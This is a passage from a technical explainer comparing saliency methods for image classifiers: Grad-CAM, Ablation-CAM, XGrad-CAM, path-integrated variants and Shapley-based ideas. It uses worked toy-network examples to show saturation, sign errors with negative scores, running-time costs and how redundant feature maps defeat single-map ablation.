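The toy network with internal saturation shows what the change from slopes to removals can achieve. Its class score is

$$y = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - m_1) + m_2,$$

where $m_1 = 2$ and $m_2 = 0.5$ are the averages of the two feature maps

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With both maps present, the score is 2.5. Setting map 1 to zero makes $m_1 = 0$. The hidden unit switches on and outputs 1, and the score becomes $2 - 2 + 0.5 = 0.5$. Setting map 2 to zero instead leaves the hidden unit off, and the score becomes 2.0. The weights are therefore

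$$\alpha_1 = \frac{2.5 - 0.5}{2.5} = 0.8, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{2.5 - 2.0}{2.5} = 0.2,$$

and the heat map is

$$0.8\,A^1 + 0.2\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3.2 & 3.2 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After rescaling, the two cells in the top row are 1 and the bottom right corner is 0.125. Grad-CAM left the top row black and lit only the corner. If map 1 responded to the body of an animal and map 2 to its tail, Grad-CAM would show only the tail, while Ablation-CAM would show the body brightly and the tail faintly.

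The sudden change that Grad-CAM showed as the evidence in map 1 grew is gone as well:

| Top-row activations in map 1 | Class score | Weight of map 1 | Weight of map 2 | Top row, rescaled | Bottom right cell, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.13 |

The hidden unit switches off between the first two lines, which took Grad-CAM's weight for map 1 from 0.5 to zero. The ablation weight hardly changes, because it depends on the difference between the present score and the score at $m_1 = 0$, not on the slope of the curve at the present point. The score and the weights stay the same between the last two lines, but the corner fades from 0.23 to 0.13. This happens because the formula multiplies each weight by the activations, and those in map 1 have almost doubled without adding anything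 to the score.

Ablation also gives sensible weights in the explosion example, where one feature map contributed $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m - 0.95)$ to the score and another contributed $2m$. With both averages at 1, removing the first map lowers the score by 0.5 and removing the second lowers it by 2. Ablation-CAM therefore weights them 1 to 4, in proportion to their contributions, whereas Grad-CAM weights them 5 to 1.

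*Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2024) summarises the argument for the method as ablation being immune to both saturation and explosion. These two examples agree with that claim, but they are easy cases because neither has two feature maps that carry the same evidence.

### Class score or class probability

Desai and Ramaswamy measure the drop in the class score, consistent with their caution about sigmoid and softmax outputs. For Grad-CAM, a saturated sigmoid was harmless apart from rounding, because it shrank every map weight by the same factor. This holds because a gradient describes a tiny step, over which the sigmoid is nearly a straight line. It does not hold for ablation, because removing a feature map can change the score enough for the sigmoid's curvature to matter.

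Take a class with a score of 10, and two feature maps whose removal lowers it to 6 and to 9:

| Removed map | Class score | Drop in score | Class probability | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 0.99995 | – |
| Map A | 6 | 4 | 0.99753 | 0.00243 |
| Map B | 9 | 1 | 0.99988 | 0.00008 |

Map A's weight is four times map B's when calculated from the score and about 31 times map B's when calculated from the probability. If the two maps were equally active in different parts of the photograph, map B's region would be a quarter as bright as map A's in the heat map based on the score, and about 3% as bright in the one based on the probability, where hardly anyone would notice it.

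The general rule follows from the formula for the sigmoid. For a large score $y$, the probability is about $1 - e^{-y}$. If a removal lowers the score by $d$ and leaves it large, the probability therefore falls by about

$$e^{-(y-d)} - e^{-y} = e^{-y}\left(e^{d} - 1\right).$$

The factor $e^{-y}$ is the same for every map, so rescaling removes it. The remaining factor grows exponentially with the drop in score. The ranking of the maps stays the same, but the map with the largest drop dominates the others.

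Rounding makes this worse, because the sigmoid's output becomes exactly 1 above a score of roughly 17. If the score is 25 and removing a map lowers it to 20, the probability is 1 both times, and the map gets a weight of zero. Only maps whose removal lowers the score below roughly 17 would get a nonzero weight. Output saturation would therefore be a real problem for an Ablation-CAM based on probabilities, even though it cannot explain the spilled Grad-CAM maps on Pascal VOC.

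Softmax adds the influence of other classes. In the earlier example with three class scores of 4, 2 and 1, the first class had a probability of 0.84. Suppose that removing a certain feature map lowers the first score to 3 and the second to 0, and leaves the third at 1. The probability of the first class is then

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^0 + e^1} \approx 0.84,$$

exactly what it was before. The map supplies a quarter of the first class's score, so its score-based weight is 0.25, but its probability-based weight is zero. Both numbers are right, for different questions.

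To find out why the network preferred the first class to the second, one could measure how much the difference between their scores drops when the map is removed. In this example, the difference rises from 2 to 3, so the map counts against the first class in that comparison. This method takes the second class into account without passing the result through a function that saturates.

### Negative weights and negative scores

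Two details of the formulas need more care than they usually get. The first is the final ReLU. The formula applies it to the sum of the weighted feature maps, so maps with negative weights still affect the result, even though Desai and Ramaswamy say the ReLU is meant to discard them.

Suppose that in one cell a map with a weight of 0.5 has an activation of 3, and a map with a weight of −0.2 has an activation of 4. The sum is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so the negative map roughly halves the cell's brightness. Discarding that map would require applying ReLU to each weight before adding up the maps, which would give 1.5. The two versions differ only in cells where evidence for the class and evidence against it overlap, which may be why the difference is easy to overlook.

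The version in the formula seems better. A negative weight means the score rises when the map is removed, so the map holds evidence against the class, and a reader would want that evidence to count. Zhou, Sun and colleagues saw the same effect in accuracy, which rose slightly for a few classes when they removed a filter.

The second detail can ruin the picture. The weight divides by the class score, and a class score can be negative. Suppose that the score is −2 and that removing a map lowers it to −3. The map supports the class, since the score is lower without it, but its weight is

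$$\frac{-2 - (-3)}{-2} = -0.5.$$

If removing a feature map raises the class score from −2 to −1, the map gets a weight of +0.5, although it is evidence against the class. When the original score is negative, every weight has the wrong sign, so the heat map highlights the regions that count against the class.

Subtracting 4.5 from the toy network's score and from the scores of all the other classes leaves every softmax probability unchanged. The score is now −2, and it falls to −4 without map 1 and to −2.5 without map 2. The drops are still 2 and 0.5, but dividing them by −2 gives weights of −1 and −0.25. Every active cell of the weighted sum is then negative, so ReLU sets them all to zero and the heat map is blank, even though the classifier's probabilities are the same as before.

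How often this matters depends on which class the user asks about. A network that recognises a photograph with confidence usually gives the winning class a positive score, although softmax does not guarantee this. With a separate sigmoid for each class, as in the Pascal VOC network, the score is negative whenever the class probability is below 0.5. A map of the evidence for an object that the network rejected will therefore be reversed.

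Desai and Ramaswamy report an experiment close to this situation. VGG-16 classified a photograph as a boxer dog with a confidence of 42%. They altered the image slightly to fool the network, which lowered the confidence to 0.02%, and computed the Ablation-CAM map for "boxer" again. The map still located the dog, which they take as a sign of robustness. They do not give the class score, which could be positive or negative at a probability of 0.02%. If it had been negative, the published formula would have marked the evidence against "boxer".

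Leaving out the division, or dividing by the absolute value of the score, corrects the signs when the score is negative and gives the same rescaled picture when it is positive. The later paper *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) first searches for a small set of feature maps that is enough on its own to preserve the predicted class. It then weights each map in the set by the drop in score from removing it, divided by the sum of these drops. Applied to both maps of the toy network, this rule gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 whatever constant one adds to the score. It would reverse the signs only if the drops added up to a negative number.

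### Running time

Grad-CAM needs one backward pass from the class score to the feature maps, whereas Ablation-CAM needs a separate forward pass for each feature map. That is 512 passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 2048 for that of ResNet-50.

Zeroing a feature map in the last convolutional layer changes nothing in the layers before it, so the software can store the maps once and rerun only the head for each ablation. Based on the layer sizes in VGG-16, one pass through the convolutional layers takes about 15.3 billion multiplications, and one pass through the head takes about 0.12 billion. All 512 ablations together take about 63 billion, roughly as many as four complete passes through the network. Rerunning the whole network for each ablation would take about 125 times as many.

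A linear head doesn't need to be rerun, because removing a map subtracts only that map's term from the class score. For ResNet-50, computing all the ablation drops for a class takes 2048 multiplications.

Measured times are much less favourable. Khadka and colleagues compared several methods on photographs from ImageNet, using a graphics processor with 12 GB of memory. Their figures, presumably in seconds per image, are averages over the networks in each group:

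| Networks | Grad-CAM | Ablation-CAM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear head: VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 | 0.0110 | 1.198 | about 109 |
| Linear head: ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 | 0.0240 | 1.546 | about 64 |
| Vision transformers: ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 | 0.0415 | 6.929 | about 167 |

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them with attention layers instead of convolutions, so the methods need some adaptation for them. For the VGG networks, the ratio is well below 512, probably because a graphics processor can handle many ablations at once. In batches of 32, for example, the 512 ablations take 16 steps.

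The figure for linear heads is odd, because the drops there need hardly any computation. The software is the likely reason. Khadka and colleagues based their comparison on an open-source PyTorch library of CAM methods, whose Ablation-CAM code is written for networks in general. The code stores the chosen layer's output but still reruns the earlier layers for every batch of ablations. When the chosen layer is the last block of ResNet-50, this needlessly repeats most of the network's computation. An implementation written for linear heads could therefore be far faster.

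For a nonlinear head, ablating fewer maps can save time. The same library tests every map by default but has an option to test only a fraction of them, chosen by their activations. It assumes that removing a skipped map would leave the score unchanged, so it gives that map a weight of zero. This is a guess about the quantity the method was designed to measure, and it can be wrong because a weakly active map can still affect the score if the head is sensitive to it.

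Removing several maps together can also reduce the running time. In *Ablation-CAM++*, Salama, Adly and Torki (2022) cluster similar feature maps, then repeatedly split each cluster to form a binary tree and measure the effect of ablating each subgroup. They prune the tree to avoid many of the splits, and report less than half the running time of Ablation-CAM.

The saving is smaller than one might expect, and pruning a group because its combined drop is small can discard maps that matter. Suppose that one map in a group adds 2 points to the score and another subtracts 2. If the score is a simple sum, removing both leaves it unchanged, so the group looks irrelevant although each map matters. Clustering reduces this risk to the extent that similar maps have similar effects, but two maps can be active in the same places and still push the score in opposite directions.

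Cluster-CAM also groups similar maps, but it departs further from ablation. It masks the input image with the average of each cluster's maps and never removes a map from the network. Feng and colleagues note that gradient-free methods need hundreds of forward passes per photograph, and they report that clustering significantly reduces both this number and the computation required.

A second or two is acceptable for a single photograph but adds up over a whole collection. At 1.2 seconds each, heat maps for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet would take almost 17 hours with Ablation-CAM, compared with about nine minutes with Grad-CAM.

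## How the ablation weight relates to the gradient

Ablation-CAM uses extra computing time to calculate the difference between two class scores, whereas Grad-CAM uses the slope at a single point. Calculus relates the difference to the slope, so we can work out when they must agree and measure how much the slope misses in a trained network.

### The ablation drop as a sum of slopes

Suppose that we fade feature map $k$ out gradually instead of switching it off in one step. Let $g(t)$ be the class score after multiplying every activation in map $k$ by $t$ and leaving the other maps alone. Then $g(1)$ is the original score $y^c$, and $g(0)$ is the score with the map ablated, $y^c_k$. A small increase $dt$ raises the activation in each cell by $A^k_{ij}\,dt$, and it raises the score by that amount times the slope for the cell. Adding this up over all the cells, and over the whole fade from 0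 to 1, gives

$$y^c - y^c_k = \int_0^1 \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \left. \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right|_{tA^k} dt.$$

The subscript $tA^k$ means that the slope is measured with map $k$ at a fraction $t$ of its strength. The left side is the ablation drop. The right side is the gradient times the activation, summed over the map's cells and averaged over the fade.

Lucas and colleagues build their method on the general form of this result, the gradient theorem, which says that integrating a function's gradient along any path between two points gives the difference between the function's values at the ends. The theorem still holds with ReLU and max pooling, because they cause jumps in the gradient but not in the score. It fails only if the score jumps, as with a threshold unit, because the integral leaves out the jump.

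The toy network with the score $y = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - m_1) + m_2$ is easy to check. Map 1 has an average of 2 and map 2 an average of 0.5. Fading map 1 in from nothing, with map 2 in place, gives:

| Fraction of map 1 present | $m_1$ | Slope in $m_1$ | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | changes from 2 to 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
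| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |

The slope of the class score is 2 as $m_1$ rises from 0 to 1, and 0 as it rises from 1 to 2. The integral of the slope is therefore $2 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 = 2$, which equals the drop in the score from 2.5 to 0.5 when $m_1$ is ablated. Grad-CAM uses only the slope at $m_1 = 2$, which is 0.

The drop is the map's average activation times the average slope during the fade. Saturation makes the slope at the end of the fade too small compared with the average slope. For map 1, the final slope is 0 and the average is 1. Explosion makes the final slope too large. In the explosion example, a map with an average activation of 1 contributed $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m - 0.95)$, so the slope is zero until the last twentieth of the fade, where it is 10. The final slope is therefore 10, while the average is 0.5.

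### Linear heads: activation strength counts twice

In a linear head the slope is constant throughout the fade, so neither error can occur. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM still produce different heat maps there.

Grad-CAM gives map $k$ a weight of $w^c_k / Z$ here. If $m_k$ is the map's average activation, removing the map lowers the score by $w^c_k m_k$, so the Ablation-CAM weight is

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k\, m_k}{y^c}.$$

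The extra factor $m_k$ changes the relative weights of the maps. In the toy network, the two maps have averages of 2 and 0.5, so a linear head with $w^c_k = 1$ for both and no constant gives a score of 2.5. Grad-CAM weights both maps at 0.25, while Ablation-CAM weights them at 0.8 and 0.2.

Both methods then multiply these weights by the activations, which are 4 in the two top cells and 2 in the bottom right corner. With Grad-CAM the three cells come to 1, 1 and 0.5, which is what each cell adds to the score. With Ablation-CAM they come to 3.2, 3.2 and 0.4, so the corner appears an eighth as bright as a top cell even though it adds half as much to the score.

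Ablation-CAM uses a map's activations twice, first in the score drop that determines the map's weight and again when it multiplies the map by that weight. Doubling all the activations in a map doubles its contribution to the score but quadruples its values in the weighted sum, ignoring the common factor $1/y^c$.

Ablation-CAM gave these same numbers for the saturated toy network, because the maps and the drops are the same. It restored the black top row there, but made the corner much too dark.

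A visible difference between Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM heat maps is not evidence of saturation. The gradient of the class score can't saturate at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, but the two methods can still disagree there on almost any photograph because some feature maps are more active than others.

### Dividing by the activation

Desai and Ramaswamy started from a formula without this problem. Their first proposal was a kind of slope, the drop divided by the norm of the feature map, which is a measure of its overall size:

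$$\frac{y^c - y^c_k}{\lVert A^k \rVert}.$$

The published Ablation-CAM formula leaves out the norm and divides by the class score instead. In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) describe this as roughly setting the norm equal to the class score.

This substitution is hard to justify. Rescaling the heat map removes the class score, but the norm differs between feature maps, so leaving it out changes the result. Computing the norm would add almost no computation, since summing a feature map's 196 activations is trivial next to a pass through VGG-16's head. Large norms would make the weights small, but rescaling corrects that too. The formula fails only for a feature map with no activation anywhere, where it divides zero by zero, and software can skip such a map.

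Leaving the norm out darkens the weakly active maps, which may make a heat map look cleaner and more concentrated. That could help in finding objects, but it does not show more accurately where the score came from.

Fu and colleagues use the plain sum of the activations as the norm, which works because the activations are never negative. The weight becomes

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{y^c - y^c_k}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}},$$

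the slope form of Ablation-CAM. For a linear head the drop is $w^c_k m_k$ and the sum is $Z m_k$, so the weight is $w^c_k / Z$, exactly the Grad-CAM weight.

The choice of norm affects the weights. Suppose one map has a single active cell with a value of 8, and another has four active cells with a value of 2 each. Both maps sum to 8, but the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is 8 for the first and 4 for the second. Dividing by this norm would give the second map twice the weight of the first, even if a linear head treated both alike.

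The slope form also removes an oddity of the published formula. As the evidence in map 1 of the saturated network grew, the bottom right corner kept fading although the score no longer changed. The table gives the brightness of that corner relative to a top-row cell:

| Top-row activations in map 1 | Class score | Published Ablation-CAM | Slope form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
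| 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

### How much the gradient misses in VGG-16

Fu and colleagues adopted the slope form because they wanted heat maps to meet two requirements. The one they call sensitivity is that the weighted activations of each feature map add up to its ablation drop:

$$y^c - y^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

This requirement is much stricter than the sensitivity requirement of Sundararajan and colleagues, under which a feature that has an effect need only get some importance. The other requirement, conservation, is that the cells of the heat map, before ReLU, add up to the class score.

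The slope form meets the sensitivity requirement by construction, but the published weight does not. In the toy network, the activations weighted by the published weight add up to 6.4 for map 1 and 0.4 for map 2, a ratio of 16 to 1, while the drops are 2 and 0.5, a ratio of 4 to 1.

Fu and colleagues then looked for a way to come close to both requirements without hundreds of forward passes. Their method, XGrad-CAM, takes an average of the slopes in which each cell counts in proportion to its activation:

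$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}\, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

In the earlier Grad-CAM example, map 1 had activations of 4 and 2 in cells with slopes of 0.4 and 0.1, and two inactive cells with slopes of 0.2 and 0.1. Grad-CAM averages all four slopes and gets 0.2. XGrad-CAM gives no weight to the inactive cells and gets $(4 \times 0.4 + 2 \times 0.1)/6 = 0.3$.

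Under XGrad-CAM, the weighted activations of a map add up to $\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\, \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, which is the integrand at the end of the fade. XGrad-CAM therefore estimates the ablation drop as if the slope were constant throughout the fade.

The paper's derivation splits each drop in the class score into the gradient-based estimate and a remainder, which it omits because it turned out to be small. By the integral formula, the remainder is exactly the error that saturation and explosion cause, so its measured size shows how far off the estimate is when VGG-16 loses one feature map at a time.

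Fu and colleagues computed the errors on ImageNet's validation photographs, at the last layer of VGG-16 that has a spatial grid, for the class that the network ranked first. The sensitivity error is the sum of the absolute differences between the weighted activations and the drops, divided by the sum of the absolute drops. The conservation error is the absolute difference between the heat map's total and the class score, divided by the absolute class score.

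| Method | Sensitivity error | Conservation error |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Ablation-CAM, slope form | 0 | 0.145 |

The gradient at the end point, with each cell weighted by its activation, differs from the ablation drops by only 8.5% of their combined size. For a fully saturated feature map, whose slopes are all zero, this gradient estimate misses the entire drop, so on an average photograph such maps can account for at most 8.5% of the combined drops.

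Most of Grad-CAM's larger error must come from how it averages the gradients, because XGrad-CAM uses the same gradients but averages them differently. Part of the 0.313 error may also be harmless. Grad-CAM's totals miss the class score by 30% on average, and if all its weights are off by a similar factor, rescaling removes that part of the error.

The average doesn't describe every map. Fu and colleagues note that the remainder is large relative to the drop for some maps, though usually ones whose removal barely changes the score. They also found that the terms they left out are rather large in shallow layers, so the result doesn't justify using plain gradients there. The test removes only one map at a time. If a second map can substitute for the removed one, the slope and the drop may both be near zero, and the error between them would not reveal the redundancy.

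Within these limits, the measurement is evidence against internal saturation as the main fault of Grad-CAM at the last layer. However, in 2026 Eshghi and colleagues still listed gradient saturation among the recurring gaps of gradient-based explanations for convolutional networks.

XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM each took 0.021 seconds per image on the researchers' graphics processor, while Ablation-CAM took 0.735 seconds. The researchers' comparisons between XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM all use the slope form, so they don't directly show how the published version of Ablation-CAM would have done.

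### Slopes that differ within one feature map

The averaging matters in VGG-16 because the slopes within a single map can differ greatly. Desai and Ramaswamy point to unit 437, where the gradients don't follow the spatial pattern of the activations.

This is unsurprising given the structure of the head. The first hidden layer weights every cell separately, and a tiny change in an activation passes the last pooling layer only if that activation is the largest in its 2×2 block. So at most 49 of the 196 slopes in a feature map can be nonzero. If a whole block is inactive, software still assigns a slope to one of its cells, and this slope enters Grad-CAM's average. It does not affect the ablation drop in the same way, because an activation of zero contributes nothing to the integral.

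Ablation corrects the weight of the map as a whole but, like any method with a single weight per map, it can't show which cells mattered. Suppose a map has an activation of 3 in both its left and right cells, and the score depends only on the left one. Grad-CAM averages the slopes of 1 and 0 and highlights both cells equally. Removing the map lowers the score by 3, so Ablation-CAM gives it a positive weight and also highlights both cells equally.

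*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) treats this as a violation of the dummy axiom, which requires that a feature that never affects the output get no importance. The paper shows that Grad-CAM can violate the axiom whenever the gradient varies across the grid, which is common in the inner layers of deeper networks.

HiResCAM, which *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* describes as a more faithful relative of Grad-CAM, multiplies each activation by its own slope before adding up the maps. In the example, it highlights only the left cell. But it still uses the slope at the end point, so saturation affects it as much as it affects Grad-CAM.

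### Integrated gradients and feature maps

For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the integrated gradients of Sundararajan and colleagues give feature $i$ an importance of

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt.$$

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over intermediate inputs, commonly 50 to 200 of them. By the gradient theorem, the importances of all the features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

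The formula for integrated gradients looks almost the same as the one for the ablation drop, and it also applies to feature maps. However, integrated gradients follow a path that fades all the maps together, whereas the path for the ablation drop fades one map while the others stay at full strength. The two methods give the same result in the toy network because the score is a sum of separate contributions from the two maps, but their results differ when one map's effect depends on another.

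Suppose the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 + m_2 - 1)$ and both averages equal 1. The score is then 1, and removing either map reduces it to zero. Each ablation drop is therefore 1, and the drops sum to twice the score because ablation attributes to each map the whole contribution that depends on both. Integrated gradients instead scales both maps up from zero together. The score stays at zero until they reach half strength and then rises with a slope of 1 in each. Each map therefore gets 0.5, and the total equals the score. Such effects explain why the slope form can have a conservation error of 0.145 in VGG-16 although its sensitivity error is zero.

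*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* proposes fading in all of the last feature maps from a background, usually zero, and dividing the change in the output among grid positions instead of among the maps. This avoids relying on a single slope and satisfies the dummy axiom, but the result is no longer a weighted sum of feature maps.

### Two path versions of Grad-CAM

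Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, fade the photograph instead of the feature maps. They brighten it in steps from black, compute a map of the Grad-CAM type at each step, and average the results:

$$L^c = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c(t)}{\partial A^k_{ij}(t)} \big(A^k(t) - A^k(0)\big) \right) dt.$$

This differs slightly from the integral that gives a map's contribution, because the formula multiplies the slope at each step by the map's total increase since the black image instead of its increase in that step. A map that saturates gets too little weight because its slopes are steep early on, while its activations are still small.

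RSI-Grad-CAM, the method of Lucas and colleagues, also brightens the photograph from black, but it multiplies each slope by the increase in the activation during that step. The sum of these products is the map's contribution to the change in score along the path. The method divides this contribution by $Z$ to get the map's weight, then multiplies the feature map by that weight. It therefore counts activation strength twice, like the published Ablation-CAM. If the head is linear and the black image produces no activation, the weight is $w^c_k m_k / Z$, and the rescaled heat map is identical to Ablation-CAM's.

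Applying the formulas to the saturated toy network shows how far the methods differ. For the methods that use a path through the image, we assume that the activations grow in proportion to its brightness.

| Method | Top-row cells, rescaled | Bottom right cell, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Actual contribution to the score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 |
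| RSI-Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.125 |
| Ablation-CAM, published weight | 1 | 0.125 |
| Ablation-CAM, slope form | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients on the feature maps | 1 | 0.5 |

Every method that looks beyond the end point recovers the top row, but only two of them get the proportions right.

On trained networks the gains are modest. Sattarzadeh and colleagues tested Integrated Grad-CAM on the 4952 test photographs of Pascal VOC 2007, taking the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. They measured how much of the heat map's brightness falls on the object, and how much confidence the network loses when it sees only the 15% of pixels that the heat map ranks highest. All figures are percentages:

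| Network | Method | Brightness on the object | Loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 55.44 | 49.47 |
| VGG-16 | Integrated Grad-CAM | 55.94 | 47.96 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 60.08 | 35.80 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Grad-CAM | 60.41 | 34.49 |

Integrated Grad-CAM improves the results about as much for ResNet-50 as for VGG-16. But ResNet-50 has a linear head, so the slopes of its class score are the same at every brightness and there is no saturation for the path to correct. For that network, Integrated Grad-CAM on the class score amounts to averaging ordinary heat maps of dimmed copies of the photograph. If this averaging alone improves the results that much, the similar gain for VGG-16 is not evidence of saturation in its head.

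Lucas and colleagues tested RSI-Grad-CAM on VGG-19 with 12,525 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. They took the gradient of the softmax probability. For some confident predictions, such as a set of guitar picks with a probability of 100%, Grad-CAM gave a heat map too faint to see.

The argument that output saturation cancels in rescaling fails here because of a small constant in their software. To avoid dividing by zero, the software added 0.00000001 to the range of the heat map before dividing by it. Once saturation shrinks the range below that constant, the rescaled map stays dark. They mention two remedies, using a smaller constant or taking the gradient from before the softmax.

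In a test of how well the network recognises the highlighted part of a photograph, Grad-CAM did best at the last convolutional block, and RSI-Grad-CAM apparently did slightly better only at the block before it. RSI-Grad-CAM placed more of its brightness inside the object's box at both blocks. Its implementation also discards cells with negative activations, contributions or increases, so the path alone may not explain the difference.

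The path methods take longer to run than Grad-CAM but usually far less time than ablation, because the number of steps doesn't depend on the number of feature maps. On ResNet-50, Sattarzadeh and colleagues measured 54.8 milliseconds per image for Integrated Grad-CAM with 20 steps, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM. They used 50 steps in the accuracy tests, but report that the results hardly change between 20 and 200.

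### Curvature at the end point

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* tries to avoid using the path. Its method, ShapleyCAM, adds a correction based on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change near the end point. The paper estimates the contribution of each position in the grid, not of each feature map, and reports that the correction typically gave more accurate explanations in tests on 12 networks.

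But the correction can't help with internal saturation in a ReLU head. The class score of such a head is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist. In the toy network at $m_1 = 2$, the slope and the curvature are both zero, so neither can be used to predict that the score falls once $m_1$ drops below 1. Applying a softmax to the scores introduces curvature, but that curvature only reflects how the class scores combine into a probability. A method has to run the head at some other point, as ablation does, to find a kink further back.

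### Attribution patching in language models

Researchers who study language models face the same choice on a larger scale. In activation patching, they replace an internal activation with its value from another prompt and rerun the model to see how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient, so a single backward pass covers all the activations. If the replacement value is zero, the estimate for a group of activations is, apart from its sign, the quantity that XGrad-CAM uses for a feature map. Attribution patching fails when attention saturates. An attention layer uses a softmax to decide how much each earlier word counts. If one word gets nearly all the weight, the gradient with respect to the softmax's inputs is close to zero, even though replacing those inputs could redirect the attention completely.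 Because these softmaxes are inside the model, they shrink some gradients and not others, so rescaling can't undo the error. Kramár and colleagues (2024) corrected for this with AtP\*, which recomputes the attention weights after the replacement and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow.

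## Redundant feature maps, which single removals miss

Feng and colleagues call Ablation-CAM immune to saturation in *Cluster-CAM*, and Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, also write that it is free from the problem. The argument has three premises:

1. Saturation means that the slope for a feature map is near zero although the class score depends on that map.
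2. Ablation-CAM does not use the slope. It compares the score with the map present to the score with the map removed.
3. If the score depends on a map, removing that map changes the score.

If all three hold, every map the score depends on gets a nonzero weight. The first two are true by definition. The third usually goes unstated, and it is false when two maps carry the same evidence.

### Two maps with the same evidence

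Suppose that the toy network has a third feature map that is an exact copy of the first. Its class score is now

$$y = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - m_1 - m_3) + m_2,$$

with $m_1 = m_3 = 2$ and $m_2 = 0.5$. The hidden unit still detects missing evidence, but it switches on only if the averages of maps 1 and 3 add up to less than 1. With all three maps present, it is off and the score is 2.5, as before.

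| Removed | Input to the hidden unit | Class score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 2.5 | – |
| Map 1 | −1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Map 3 | −1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Map 2 | −3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Maps 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Removing either copy does not lower the score because the other keeps the hidden unit off. Ablation-CAM therefore gives maps 1 and 3 a weight of zero, and its heat map shows only the bottom right corner. Grad-CAM produces the same heat map because the slopes for both copies are also zero. Yet the top row, where the two copies are active, accounts for 2 of the 2.5 points.

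As map 1 fades out, map 3 stays at full strength and keeps the hidden unit off, so the slope stays at zero and the ablation drop is zero too.

The black top row is misleading whether or not this redundancy counts as saturation, which depends on the definition. In the sense used so far, neither copy is saturated, because removing it alone would not change the score. Ablation-CAM is immune to saturation in that narrow sense almost by definition. *A-FMI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also lists redundancy and gradient saturation as separate problems.

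Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) raised this objection in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, three years before Ablation-CAM appeared, though they use "saturation" more broadly. The objection applies to methods that change one input or neuron at a time, for example by covering part of an image or simulating a single mutation in a DNA sequence. Their example amounts to the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$ with both inputs equal to 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output unchanged, and both gradients are zero. They conclude that such methods, like gradients, may underestimate features whose contribution has saturated.

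Redundancy is often partial. If both copies in the toy network are weaker, each can cover for only some of the loss of the other:

| Average of each copy | Slope for each copy | Drop with one removed | Drop with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the first two lines, ablation gives a nonzero effect where the gradient is zero, but the effect is smaller than the two maps' combined contribution. Ablation shows less of the evidence as the evidence gets stronger, the same oddity that internal saturation caused in Grad-CAM.

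A small ablation drop can therefore mean that the network does not use the map or that other maps compensate for its removal. The same ambiguity affects the finding of Morcos and colleagues that removing highly selective maps did no more damage than removing others. Removing maps in pairs would reveal two identical maps, but VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 130,816 pairs, and the test would still miss three identical maps. Testing triples would take over 22 million runs of the head.

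### Shapley values

Game theory has a standard way to divide a joint result among the cooperating players who produced it, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Here the players are the feature maps, and the result is the class score.

Start with every map at zero, put the maps back one at a time, and record how much each raises the score when it returns. The increase depends on which maps are already back, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average:

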